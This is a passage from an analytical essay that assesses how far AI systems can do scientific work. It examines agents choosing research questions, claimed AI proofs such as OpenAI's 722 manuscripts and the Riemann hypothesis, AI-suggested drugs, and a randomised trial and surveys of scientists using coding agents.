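Ko Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, let agents choose the question. People set only the general area, in one or two sentences. Fujimura reported every run of the final system, so nobody could pick out the best papers.

Those sentences mattered a great deal. During development, an agent with no assigned field considered two questions, chose a variant of the birthday problem (how likely it is that people in a group share a birthday) and finished in 12 minutes, though it had three hours. When the instructions specified computer science, the agents mostly studied computer systems and AI tools. In one run, 7 of the 15 candidate questions were about topics such as compression and storage, apparently because the agent's instructions limited its disk space. Fujimura then removed the field and suggested societal problems instead, and 14 of the next 15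 candidates were about those. Other instructions also changed between runs, but these results suggest that the AI did not choose the topic unaided.

In the five final runs, an agent using the model gpt-6.1-sol wrote 77 candidate questions, chose one per run and wrote a complete paper on it. The agent worked on a laptop for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before submitting each draft, and nobody advised it on the research. In each run, a second model criticised the agent's top five questions. The criticism improved every study's design but never changed which question the agent chose.

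No run had access to the others' work, yet four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data, and the last two used the same inventory of American wetlands. Two other AI models reviewed the finished papers and rated their correctness at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but their novelty at only 3.0 and 2.2. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that the study's design had made the main answer partly predictable.

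Fujimura concludes that the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't fixed by the design. The papers fit that conclusion, but no human specialist rated the questions, and TASTE gives little reason to trust AI models' opinions of what is worth studying. The instructions also required a recent technology, public data and a public source of correct answers, which would have narrowed anyone's choice.

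*PreScience* (2026), a larger experiment from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), found a similar narrowing when it simulated 12 months of AI research. Each month, software predicted which authors would work together and which earlier papers they would build on. A language model then wrote a title and abstract for each predicted paper, and the simulation added these to the literature for the next month.

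Each simulated paper differed from the older literature about as much as a real paper would, but the simulated papers grew more alike over time. As a group, they were less diverse and less novel than human researchers' papers. The predicted teams and reading lists were more varied than the real ones, so the variety was lost when the language model wrote the contribution.

This may be partly because the model's task was to predict papers, and the safest prediction is a typical one. A model told to surprise its readers might produce more variety. The strongest model that Ai2 tested for writing contributions, GPT-5, is also well out of date now. But Fujimura's agents were newer, were told to avoid obvious questions, and still kept returning to the same data.

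A scientist who asks an AI for one research question won't notice this problem. The suggestion may be sensible, and a thousand colleagues may have received it too. The AI has done the task for that scientist, but a field that relied on it would explore fewer ideas.

### Links between fields that specialists had to steer

Schwartz has since tried to use one of AI's advantages, its knowledge of many fields. This time, for *Claude-shaped science* (2026), he let Claude look for problems that suited it. The result was BootLoops, a collection of programs for exact calculation that a language model can run and extend.

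Physicists use Feynman integrals to predict the outcomes of particle collisions, and they have sophisticated methods for calculating these integrals. Schwartz explains in *BootLoops* (2026) that the same methods apply to integrals biologists use to decide which of several evolutionary trees best fits their data. Biologists usually estimate those integrals by random sampling, and few people know both subjects well enough to make the connection.

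Claude found links of this kind to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. According to the summary of Schwartz's essay, they were often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first". An ecologist whose field counts are uncertain by 20 per cent, for example, may have little use for an integral exact to a hundred digits. Schwartz worked with specialists to steer the project towards questions that mattered in their fields.

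This is good evidence that AI can supply ideas, including some that people would find hard to come up with. The specialists judged which ideas mattered, which is hard to learn from papers because scientists rarely publish their reasons for ignoring something. By the standards used for other tasks, Claude's search for links succeeded under supervision. To estimate how much supervision it needed, we would have to know how many links the specialists examined and how many they rejected.

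### A test for your own field

A research group can test an AI's judgement on the group's own problems in a few months if it chooses problems that allow small pilot studies. The group should write down the rules of the test before it sees any answers.

1. **Separate experiments from questions.** Record who set the general area and what information the AI received. If a person narrowed the field to one disease and one data set, the AI didn't make that choice.
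2. **Test the choice of experiments on old decisions.** Take a finished but unpublished project and cut off its notes at a point where the group had to decide what to do next. Give the same notes to the AI and to colleagues who don't know what happened. Each proposes an experiment and predicts the result. Run the proposals where that is cheap, and compare what each one achieved for the same cost.
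3. **Collect questions from both sides.** Ask the AI for one question in each of 20 fresh sessions and keep every answer. Count how many are essentially the same. Collect 20 from colleagues in the same format, and have somebody rewrite both sets in one style so that judges can't recognise the AI's prose.
4. **Let experts judge them blind.** Give at least three specialists enough time to search the literature. They should score alone, discuss their disagreements and score again. If they still agree with one another hardly more than half the time, their scores can't show whether the AI has good judgement.
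5. **Try some of the questions.** Draw lots to select several from each side, including some that the experts disliked. Give each the same budget for a pilot study, then ask different experts to judge the results without knowing where the questions came from.
6. **Keep the AI's own choice separate from the expert's.** An AI may offer ten questions of which one is excellent. If a scientist had to find that one, the AI passed only under supervision. To test it unaided, ask it to choose from its own list and grade that choice.

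The number of comparisons limits what the group can learn. If it compares 25 pairs, each with one choice from the AI and one from a colleague, either side has to win at least 18 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A smaller advantage takes far more pairs to detect. If the AI's choice were really better 60 per cent of the time, the group would need about 200 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few groups make that many important decisions in a year, so several groups in the same field would probably have to pool theirs.

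## Check the discoveries credited to AI

A real discovery avoids one weakness of benchmarks, because nobody can have leaked the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. But benchmark designers fix the tasks in advance and count the failures, while a company can wait for a success and announce only that. Five questions recover most of the missing information:

1. Who chose the problem? A famous open problem comes with an exact statement and a history of failed approaches, so solving it doesn't require finding a good question.
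2. How many attempts did people make, including those on other problems?
3. How much did people steer? An expert may have supplied the key idea or only typed in the question.
4. Who or what checked the result?
5. Is the result new, and does it matter to the field?

The last question excludes some impressive work. According to Kagan-Kans, a Turkish physicist wrote in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. That work had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand. This is good evidence that AI can calculate, but it isn't a discovery, and the model may have seen the thesis or papers based on it.

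### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Mathematicians had posed the problems, and OpenAI chose which ones to try. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

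That leaves little room for steering, but readers can check only part of the account. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI also says that one of the most striking results, about the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average may be a poor guide to how much work went into that result.

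A full record of the work, including prompts and logs, would also let outsiders judge disputes about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, mathematicians were trading rumours about where the proof had come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

By 10 October, 42 per cent of the results had complete certificates from the proof checker Lean. But a certificate covers only the formal statement of a result. Johan Commelin, whose organisation maintains a large library of Lean proofs, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some certificates seemed to prove less than the papers claimed, though he hadn't confirmed this himself.

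Papers without a certificate need an expert reader, and even an expert can't always check them. Mihalis Dafermos, who studies the mathematics of black holes at Princeton, told Quanta Magazine that several papers in his area were too vague to count as proofs, so he couldn't point to a specific flaw in them. Daniel Litt suggested treating the papers as something like "raw data" for now.

The release also contains important mathematics. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal. They also count 90 solutions to problems on a list of the 500 most important, but AI models ranked that list, and models haven't been shown to judge importance reliably. A specialist's reaction is better evidence. One of the ten earlier results OpenAI announced in August answered a question about quantum computing that Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate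 student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that he felt the importance of several of these problems "in my bones".

### What a success rate of 9 per cent means

Most headlines gave the number of papers or solutions. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) also gave the number of problems the model had attempted, about 4,000, so the success rate is

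372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3 per cent

Even this includes partial progress. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 per cent, which gives roughly these figures:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of all attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| Special case solved | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 38 | 0.9% |
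| No reported progress | 3,628 | 90.7% |

Making progress on 9 per cent of these problems is a strong result, because they had no known answers. A mathematician who made progress on one major open problem in eleven, after a few hours on each, would be extraordinarily productive. AI could also have a much higher success rate on ordinary problems, which the 9 per cent doesn't measure. Mathematicians spend much of their time on these, such as lemmas and examples that they expect to be able to work out.

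But the summary "AI can solve open problems" misleads someone with one particular problem in mind. If that problem is like those on OpenAI's list, a single prompt to the same model has about a 6 per cent chance of solving it completely.

More attempts might help. If every attempt at every problem had a 9.3 per cent chance of making progress, ten attempts at each would bring progress on about 62 per cent of them (1 − 0.907¹⁰). In practice the gain would probably be much smaller, because some problems are far harder than others and the model has already tried the easy ones.

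The success rate depends on the list of problems as much as on the model. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. For the ten results in August, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the rate 2 per cent. A company can raise its rate by choosing easier problems, so even if all three figures are right, they don't show that the model got better and then worse.

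Failures also add to the cost. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for an average result costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total per result is about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still much less than a mathematician's annual salary. Paying people to read the proofs may cost more than the computing. If the model had written a confidently worded proof for all 4,000 problems, more than nine in ten would have been wrong or incomplete, and without a proof checker people would have had to find the good ones.

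### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the 372 problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It implies limits on how closely fast methods can approximate the best solutions to many problems. One such problem is dividing the people in a network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible cross between the groups. Finding the best division takes too long for large networks, but a method from the 1990s quickly finds one with at least 87.8 per cent as many crossings as the best. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

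The proof has a Lean certificate, but hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs when Aaronson (2026) described it in *The Mathocalypse*. Scott Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, told him that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" built by a strange recursive construction. A code here is a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, and codes are a standard ingredient in such proofs.

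She also found the citations often irrelevant and the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from AI. Her assessment is credible because it includes both praise for the proof's originality and complaints about the writing, and because she had hoped to prove the conjecture herself, so she had little reason to flatter the proof.

People posed the problem, and OpenAI picked it as one of about 4,000. A machine checked the proof, and the result is both new and important. The question about steering is the hardest of the five to answer, because "most" results came from a single prompt and this one may not have.

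### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula predicts approximately how many primes there are below any number x, and the size of its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much larger than the square root of x.

Progress came in three steps in 2026, and people were involved to a different degree in each.

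In August, an unreleased version of Claude proved a new result about the zeta function, though it fell well short of proving the hypothesis. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude produced 31 million tokens over two sessions. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seemed to provide one. Sumner could hardly have supplied that idea, so the result is unusually clear evidence of what a model can do without an expert.

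OpenAI's October release included a stronger result, that the zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10²⁴, those limits are 10²¹ and 10¹², ignoring smaller factors. Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the hypothesis itself.

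On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) describes the announcement as a four-page note and adds that the method extends to a more general version of the hypothesis. The proof itself is millions of lines of Lean code. According to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), Alpöge told readers that the argument took up more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

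No result of 2026 is more important, but it is weak evidence of what AI can do unaided. The Straits Times credited Claude in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026), but Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude". An expert in number theory who works with a model may choose the strategy, recognise a promising partial result or find a way forward when the argument stalls, and a proof checker can't show who did what. The proof supports the claim that AI can make an expert far more capable, but a reader would need the record of Alpöge's exchanges with Claude to use it as evidence of unaided performance.

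### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this isn't true in some larger number systems. If we allow the square root of −5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits any further. A structure called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in each system.

In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups for systems built from square roots. One prediction is that when the square root is of a negative number, the group has, on average, exactly two elements whose fifth power is the identity (the group's equivalent of the number 1). The number of these elements in each group is 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5, so an average of two means that most groups have only the identity and a minority have five or more.

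Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding statement for three multiplications in 1971. For five, nobody could show that the average was even finite. The best earlier result, from 2000, allowed it to grow roughly as the fourth root of the size of the systems considered, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). For systems up to size 10¹², that gives an upper bound of about 1,000, while the correct average is 2.

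Google DeepMind posted a 191-page proof in December 2026, with a 70-page companion paper. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic, a system of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, generated the arguments. The system also translated the main theorems into Lean, which accepted them without added assumptions.

One person, the Concordia University mathematician Carlo Pagano, guided the agents, so the result was supervised. That is still a small amount of human labour for 261 pages of new number theory. How much he contributed depends on what he told the agents. "Try the case of five next" would leave nearly all the thinking to them, while "use this technique to control the error term" might give them the central idea.

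The Cohen-Lenstra conjecture covers every odd prime, but DeepMind proved it only for the prime 5. The title of Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) overstates the result, though the article itself correctly calls it one case.

### Three medical ideas tested on tissue and patients

Discoveries in medicine need different checks. Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked Google's Co-Scientist to suggest existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist is one of several systems that *Quo Vadis?* describes as teams of agents that criticise and improve one another's proposals. It suggested three kinds of drug, and Peltz chose two more himself. His group tested all five on tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. In 2025 the group reported that two of the AI's three suggestions reduced the scarring without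 harming the cells, and that neither of Peltz's did.

Peltz chose the disease and the AI chose the drugs, so this is a rare direct comparison between an AI's judgement and an expert's, but it covers only five drugs. If exactly two of the five work, and who picked them makes no difference, there is a 30% chance that both will be among the AI's three. The AI proposed a new use for existing drugs, including vorinostat, which doctors already use against a form of cancer. Tests on tissue in a dish can't show whether the new use will help patients.

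Rentosertib has gone further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to block in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib to block it. Xu, Ren and colleagues published a trial with 71 patients in Nature Medicine in June 2025. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could force out an average of 98 millilitres more air in one breath than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could force out 20 millilitres less.

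This is the best of the three results, but the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide. They ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 with the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 with the placebo. The drug may work very well, or chance may account for much of the difference.

The third drug shows how an early result can mislead. Recursion, a company that uses machine learning to compare images of diseased and treated cells, tested a compound called REC-994 on people with clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. In a trial with 62 patients, brain scans after a year hinted that the higher dose was shrinking the clusters. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

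Insilico and Recursion used specialised systems, so their results are little help in judging claims about language models, such as the Princeton professor's. In all three cases, people also chose the disease, ran the experiments and decided what to do next. Three cases aren't enough to calculate a success rate, which would require a list of every candidate the companies tested, including those they dropped before making them public.

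### Why a proof is quicker to check than a drug

The file containing a formal proof has everything needed to check it, and Lean can usually do so in minutes or hours. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, and running it again gives the same result. A proof also covers every case, so with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody would need to test a sample of zeros.

A claim that a drug slows lung disease is about bodies, and the evidence isn't in any file until someone has treated patients and waited. Patients differ, and some improve or decline for reasons unrelated to the drug, so a trial needs enough of them for the differences to average out. A standard formula gives the number. Suppose the true benefit of rentosertib is 60 millilitres, about half of what the trial found, and that patients' results vary with a standard deviation of 180 millilitres, about as much as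 they did in the trial. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit by the usual statistical standard, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (180 ÷ 60)² = 141 patients

The 1.96 comes from the statistical standard and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The published trial had 18 patients on the dose that did best. Faster computers could help design the larger trial and analyse the data, but the treatment would still take twelve weeks.

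A failed experiment is also harder to interpret than a failed proof, where Lean identifies the step it rejects. If a drug has no effect on liver tissue, the idea may be wrong, the dose too low or the tissue too unlike a real liver. A successful result applies only to conditions like those tested, as Recursion found when a disappointing year followed a promising one.

When results can be checked quickly, people can pick out the 9 per cent of AI's attempts that worked, and a company can train its models on their own successes. We should therefore expect AI's discoveries in biology, where checking is slower, to lag behind those in mathematics even if its ideas are equally good in both.

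### From one discovery to a whole job

People often cite discoveries to support the 90 per cent claim. They argue that if an AI solved a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades, it must be better than the experts, so it can surely do most of their work, which is mostly easier.

Part of this is sound. Solving a hard problem is good evidence that a model can solve easier problems of the same kind. For example, a model that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture can very probably prove most of the lemmas in an ordinary paper on the same subject. This inference isn't certain, because AI's abilities are uneven, and the models publicly available in September couldn't solve dozens of the problems in Matt Baker's notebooks.

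It is less clear how often the AI would succeed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's results in research mathematics an "existence proof" that it can make highly significant contributions. This description is right because one example proves that something is possible, but a research group that wants to hand over its daily work also needs to know how often the AI fails.

The argument goes wrong when it moves from problems to other tasks, because a system that can do what people find hard may still be unable to do what they find easier. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it couldn't play draughts or do most of a chess professional's work, such as explaining its moves to a beginner or organising a tournament.

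One reply is that proving a famous conjecture involves many tasks, unlike choosing a chess move. The prover has to know the literature, pick a strategy, notice when it is failing, invent new mathematical objects, calculate and look for mistakes. OpenAI's model had no list of legal moves to choose from. If it did all this from one prompt, it performed a large part of a mathematician's job.

This reply is largely right, and it makes the proofs of 2026 much better evidence than Deep Blue's victory. To see how far it goes, we can go through a mathematician's tasks one at a time:

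| Task | Evidence from the proofs of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Know and use the literature | Strong, although Moshkovitz found many of the citations irrelevant |
| Choose a method and abandon bad ones | Strong for the problems that AI solved |
| Invent new constructions | Strong, as with the code in the Unique Games proof |
| Calculate and check | Strong where Lean accepted the result, mixed elsewhere |
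| Explain the result to colleagues | Poor, according to several of the experts who tried to read the papers |
| Choose a problem worth solving | Almost none, because people had posed the famous problems decades earlier |
| Teach, supervise and referee | None |

Someone who mainly proves theorems probably spends most of their research hours on the tasks in the first four rows. So for a mathematician, it is reasonable to infer from the discoveries that AI can do the work that fills most research hours, as long as the claim is about what AI can do in principle and not how reliably it does it. The same inference doesn't hold for the whole working week, because teaching and similar work take up so much of it.

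The reply is weakest on the row about choosing problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) in June that he solves a problem as part of a broader programme, while the models "don't have broader agendas". His admission is more credible because his employer benefits from high opinions of its models, though he was speaking about models from before the autumn. Choosing a problem may also draw on some of the same judgement as choosing a method, but these proofs can't show whether the models have the judgement to choose problems, because nobody asked them to choose any.

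### Does success in mathematics carry over to other sciences?

The astrophysicist Adam Frank thinks AI's success in mathematics mostly doesn't carry over to other sciences. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) argues that mathematics, like chess, was always going to suit machines because it follows formal rules. Other sciences, he argues, advance by experiment, and AI can't anticipate what a new experiment will reveal. Much of what they study, from planets to societies, also can't be derived from axioms, so someone first has to notice that it exists.

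He is right that a proof provides little evidence about experimental skill. But human scientists can't anticipate the results of new experiments either, which is why they run experiments. And if mathematics had obviously been easy for machines, AI researchers would not have expected machines to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem.

Gary Marcus described the uncertainty more carefully in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's release. He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell which. "No generality whatsoever" now looks too strong, at least for leading models in general, because GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of TheoPhysEval's 50 physics calculations, and no proof checker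 covers those calculations. But they had definite answers, as the maths problems did. The drugs are better evidence on biology. In those cases, the AI's part ended with a suggestion, which people then spent months or years testing.

Even in mathematics, a solution may not be the most valuable thing a researcher produces. David Bessis thinks the real innovation in one of his papers, which he never formally published, was the definitions that made its theorem possible, rather than the theorem itself. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he recalls that the definitions ended up in a 700-page book, and that he used one of them to solve a classical problem and got the credit for the solution.

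The value of those definitions became clear only as other people used them, and mathematicians can judge AI's inventions the same way. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in OpenAI's release already cited its result on the zeta function, and that outside follow-up work had begun within days. The strange code in the Unique Games proof will be harder to judge this way, because someone has to understand it before anyone can use it in another proof.

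## Measure the effect on working scientists

An AI that can prove a famous conjecture may still make little difference to an ordinary scientist with data to clean, a paper to revise and a class to teach. To measure the difference, we would have to compare what she produces with AI to what she would have produced in the same months without it. Nobody can observe that hypothetical output, so every study of working scientists needs a substitute for it.

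### Why draw lots

Comparing scientists who use AI with colleagues who don't can mislead, because people who take up a new tool early differ from those who don't. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. One in five regularly used a coding agent such as Claude Code, which writes and runs analysis code by itself. The share was 39 per cent among economists and 4 per cent among education researchers. Doctoral students and postdocs were more than twice as likely as tenured professors to use one, and researchers at top universities were 40 per cent more likely than others.

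Users had also posted about 75 per cent more working papers (drafts made public before journal review) in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The agents may have helped, or ambitious people with good data may write more papers anyway and also try new tools first.

A randomised trial removes this doubt by letting chance decide who gets the tool. Ambition, good data and light teaching loads should then be about equally common in both groups, so the tool is the most likely cause of any later difference too large to be luck. This is the strongest test of whether AI is taking over enough work to change what scientists produce.

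Trials have weaknesses too. They take months, and the tools go out of date in the meantime. They measure the effect of receiving a tool, which may be much smaller than its effect for people skilled at using it. They also can't show what happens to a whole field once everyone has the tool. Usage logs, surveys and publication records can fill some of these gaps.

### A lottery for Claude Code

Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers ran a trial of this kind and published the results in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026). They recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists at universities in the United States and Canada. They separately followed the 248 who already used coding agents, and randomly assigned the other 960 to two groups. The treatment group of 400 received a tutorial and two months of Claude Max, a subscription that includes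 Claude Code, worth about $200 in total. The remaining 560 were the control group.

The lottery assigned whole departments, so people in the control group were less likely to pick up the tool from a nearby colleague. *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports that the team registered the outcomes it would measure and its statistical models in advance. After six months, 82 per cent of the Claude group and 79 per cent of the control group answered the final survey. Both rates are high and they are similar, so dropouts probably didn't distort the comparison much.

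Massenkoff works at Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid post there during the study. MIT's Sloan School of Management funded the study, and Anthropic supplied the accounts and the computing for the analysis. The main result doesn't flatter Anthropic, so these ties are less of a reason to distrust it.

The Claude group started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group, but didn't clearly produce more papers. The team estimated a 3.5 per cent increase in working papers, journal submissions and resubmissions combined, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 6.4 per cent fall to a 14.5 per cent rise.

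The Claude group did use AI more, mainly in the middle of a project. The percentages are the shares of researchers who had used AI for each step of a recent paper:

| Step | Claude group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | 34% | 25% | 9 points |
| Analysis and coding | 42% | 35% | 7 points |
| Robustness checks (does the result survive other assumptions?) | 39% | 28% | 11 points |

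The groups hardly differed in their use of AI to generate ideas or design studies.

In absolute terms, the gain in projects was small. *Anthropic 最新研究* (郑佳美, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reports that people in the Claude group used the tool for about 0.9 hours a day more than they otherwise would have, and that each extra project took about three more hours of use a day for six months. That works out at 0.3 extra projects per person (0.9 ÷ 3). If 0.3 is 14 per cent of the usual number, a researcher in the control group started about two projects in six months.

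Participants counted their own projects and knew whether they had won the lottery. A count of projects is probably more reliable than an estimate of hours saved, which METR's programmers got badly wrong. But a project is easy to start, and someone with a free tool may start one just to try the tool.

The 248 people who had taken up agents on their own did much better:

| Compared with the control group | Given Claude Code by lottery | Already using agents |
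|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers posted or submitted | +3.5% | +27% |
| Quality score, in standard deviations | +0.02 | +0.28 |

Claude Opus 5.5 graded the quality of the papers. A rise of 0.28 standard deviations would move an average paper from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and a rise of 0.02 would move it to the 51st. A language model may give higher grades to papers that another language model helped to write, but that bias should have raised the Claude group's score too, and that score hardly changed.

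A study without a lottery would have had only the right-hand column, which could have been reported as evidence that coding agents raise output by 27 per cent. According to the trial's paper, much of that advantage probably comes from the kind of people who adopt early. Some of it may still be due to the agents, since early adopters had more practice and used AI for more stages of their research, including writing.

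### Why more projects didn't mean more papers

Six months may be too short to show a rise in papers. If a social science project takes a year from its start to its first submission, every paper submitted during the trial would have begun before it, and the extra projects couldn't become papers until after the last survey. If people finish the new projects at the usual rate, output should rise in 2027.

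But the delay doesn't fully explain the result, because participants also had older projects that were nearly done. An agent could have helped finish those by running the last robustness checks or the extra analyses a referee had asked for, but the trial found no clear sign that it did.

Many people in the Claude group also didn't use the tool much, and some in the control group got one for themselves. After six months, 46 per cent of the Claude group and 27 per cent of the control group were regular users of coding agents. The trial therefore compared more use with less, which dilutes any effect. Suppose regular use doubled a person's output, everyone was otherwise equally productive, and the two shares had been the same throughout. The Claude group's output, relative to the control group's, would then be

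(0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 2) ÷ (0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 2) = 1.46 ÷ 1.27 = 1.15

That is a rise of 15 per cent, just above the top of the confidence interval. If regular use raised output by 50 per cent, the rise would be 8 per cent, well inside the interval. So the trial is some evidence that agents didn't double people's output of papers within six months, but it could easily have missed a gain of 50 per cent.

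A third explanation is that coding wasn't holding most people up. Among researchers who didn't use agents, 56 per cent called getting data at least a moderate constraint and 49 per cent said the same of writing, but only 34 per cent named cleaning data and coding. In the Claude group, 55 per cent said the tool made their work faster or coding easier. Only 6 per cent said it gave them more time to think or write, and the team found no sign that people had moved hours from coding to writing.

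If this explanation is right, people who spend most of their time coding should benefit most. Among participants who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial, the Claude group produced 23.6 per cent more papers. But the team hadn't registered this comparison in advance, and anyone who divides participants in enough ways will find a group with a large effect by chance. A second trial that recruited only people who mostly code could settle whether the effect is real.

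The tool's interface may also have affected what people used it for. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window for typed commands. The authors suspect that people who open a terminal think of coding jobs and don't think of asking it to find a data set or draft a discussion section, but the trial didn't test this.

Delegating more than the coding to an agent also takes preparation. A project's research question may be in a grant application, its definitions in someone's notes and its reasons for excluding certain people in an email. Without these documents, an agent has to guess. It may delete every survey response with a missing answer, even if most of those responses came from one group of people. The code would run correctly, but the sample would be skewed. A colleague would probably ask first. Two free months may not be long enough to learn how to give an agent this background.

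All of these explanations could hold even if Claude were good at the analysis. If it did all of a scientist's coding perfectly while she waited a year for access to tax records, she would publish no sooner. The trial therefore can't refute the Princeton professor's estimate of what AI can do, but it is a good reason not to treat that estimate as a forecast of how many papers scientists will write. The free subscriptions also began in spring 2026, so the result may not apply to newer models. On METR's fixed research task, people with a model from June worked 1.8 times as fast as people with one from February.

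### Nearly seven hours a week

Surveys have covered more fields than any trial so far. In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues published a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research.

Seven hours is 17.5 per cent of a 40-hour week, which is a large saving for a technology this new but far below 90 per cent. The two figures needn't conflict, because supervising the AI takes time and scientists can save hours only on tasks they have given it.

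Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If a scientist reports saving seven hours but forgot to subtract the more than a quarter of it she spent checking, her real saving is less than five and a quarter hours.

She may also have misjudged the seven hours, as METR's programmers misjudged their own savings. Nobody timed these scientists, so the average measures how much time they believe they save.

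Their answers about bottlenecks are probably more reliable, because respondents didn't have to imagine a week without AI. About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Together with the trial, this suggests that AI has sped up the parts of research done on a computer, so work now piles up waiting for the other parts.

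A growing backlog can mislead because it may include many ideas that aren't worth testing. If AI suggests fifty hypotheses and forty are poor, the backlog grows by fifty, but the laboratory loses nothing by leaving those forty untested. The survey figure would be more informative with an estimate of how many of the waiting ideas deserve an experiment.

The biggest limit is the sample. The team recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract people who use AI a lot, and nearly half of the respondents said they used it every day. With a random sample of 637, the margin of error on 44 per cent would be about four percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation in who is sampled, so it doesn't apply if keen users were more likely to join the panels. A survey that missed scientists who have never found a use for AI would overstate the average saving.

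### What scientists ask AI to do

Usage logs don't depend on scientists' memories because they record the requests themselves. Anthropic's 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 consist of 128,914 chats with Claude and 78,135 sessions with Claude Code. Data analysis accounts for 33.7 per cent of the chats and 48.1 per cent of the Claude Code sessions, compared with 27.6 per cent of research time by SciNet's estimate. Writing makes up 32 per cent of the chats, twice its share of research time. Scientists seldom used either product to generate ideas or gather data, the activities they had ranked as most important to their results.

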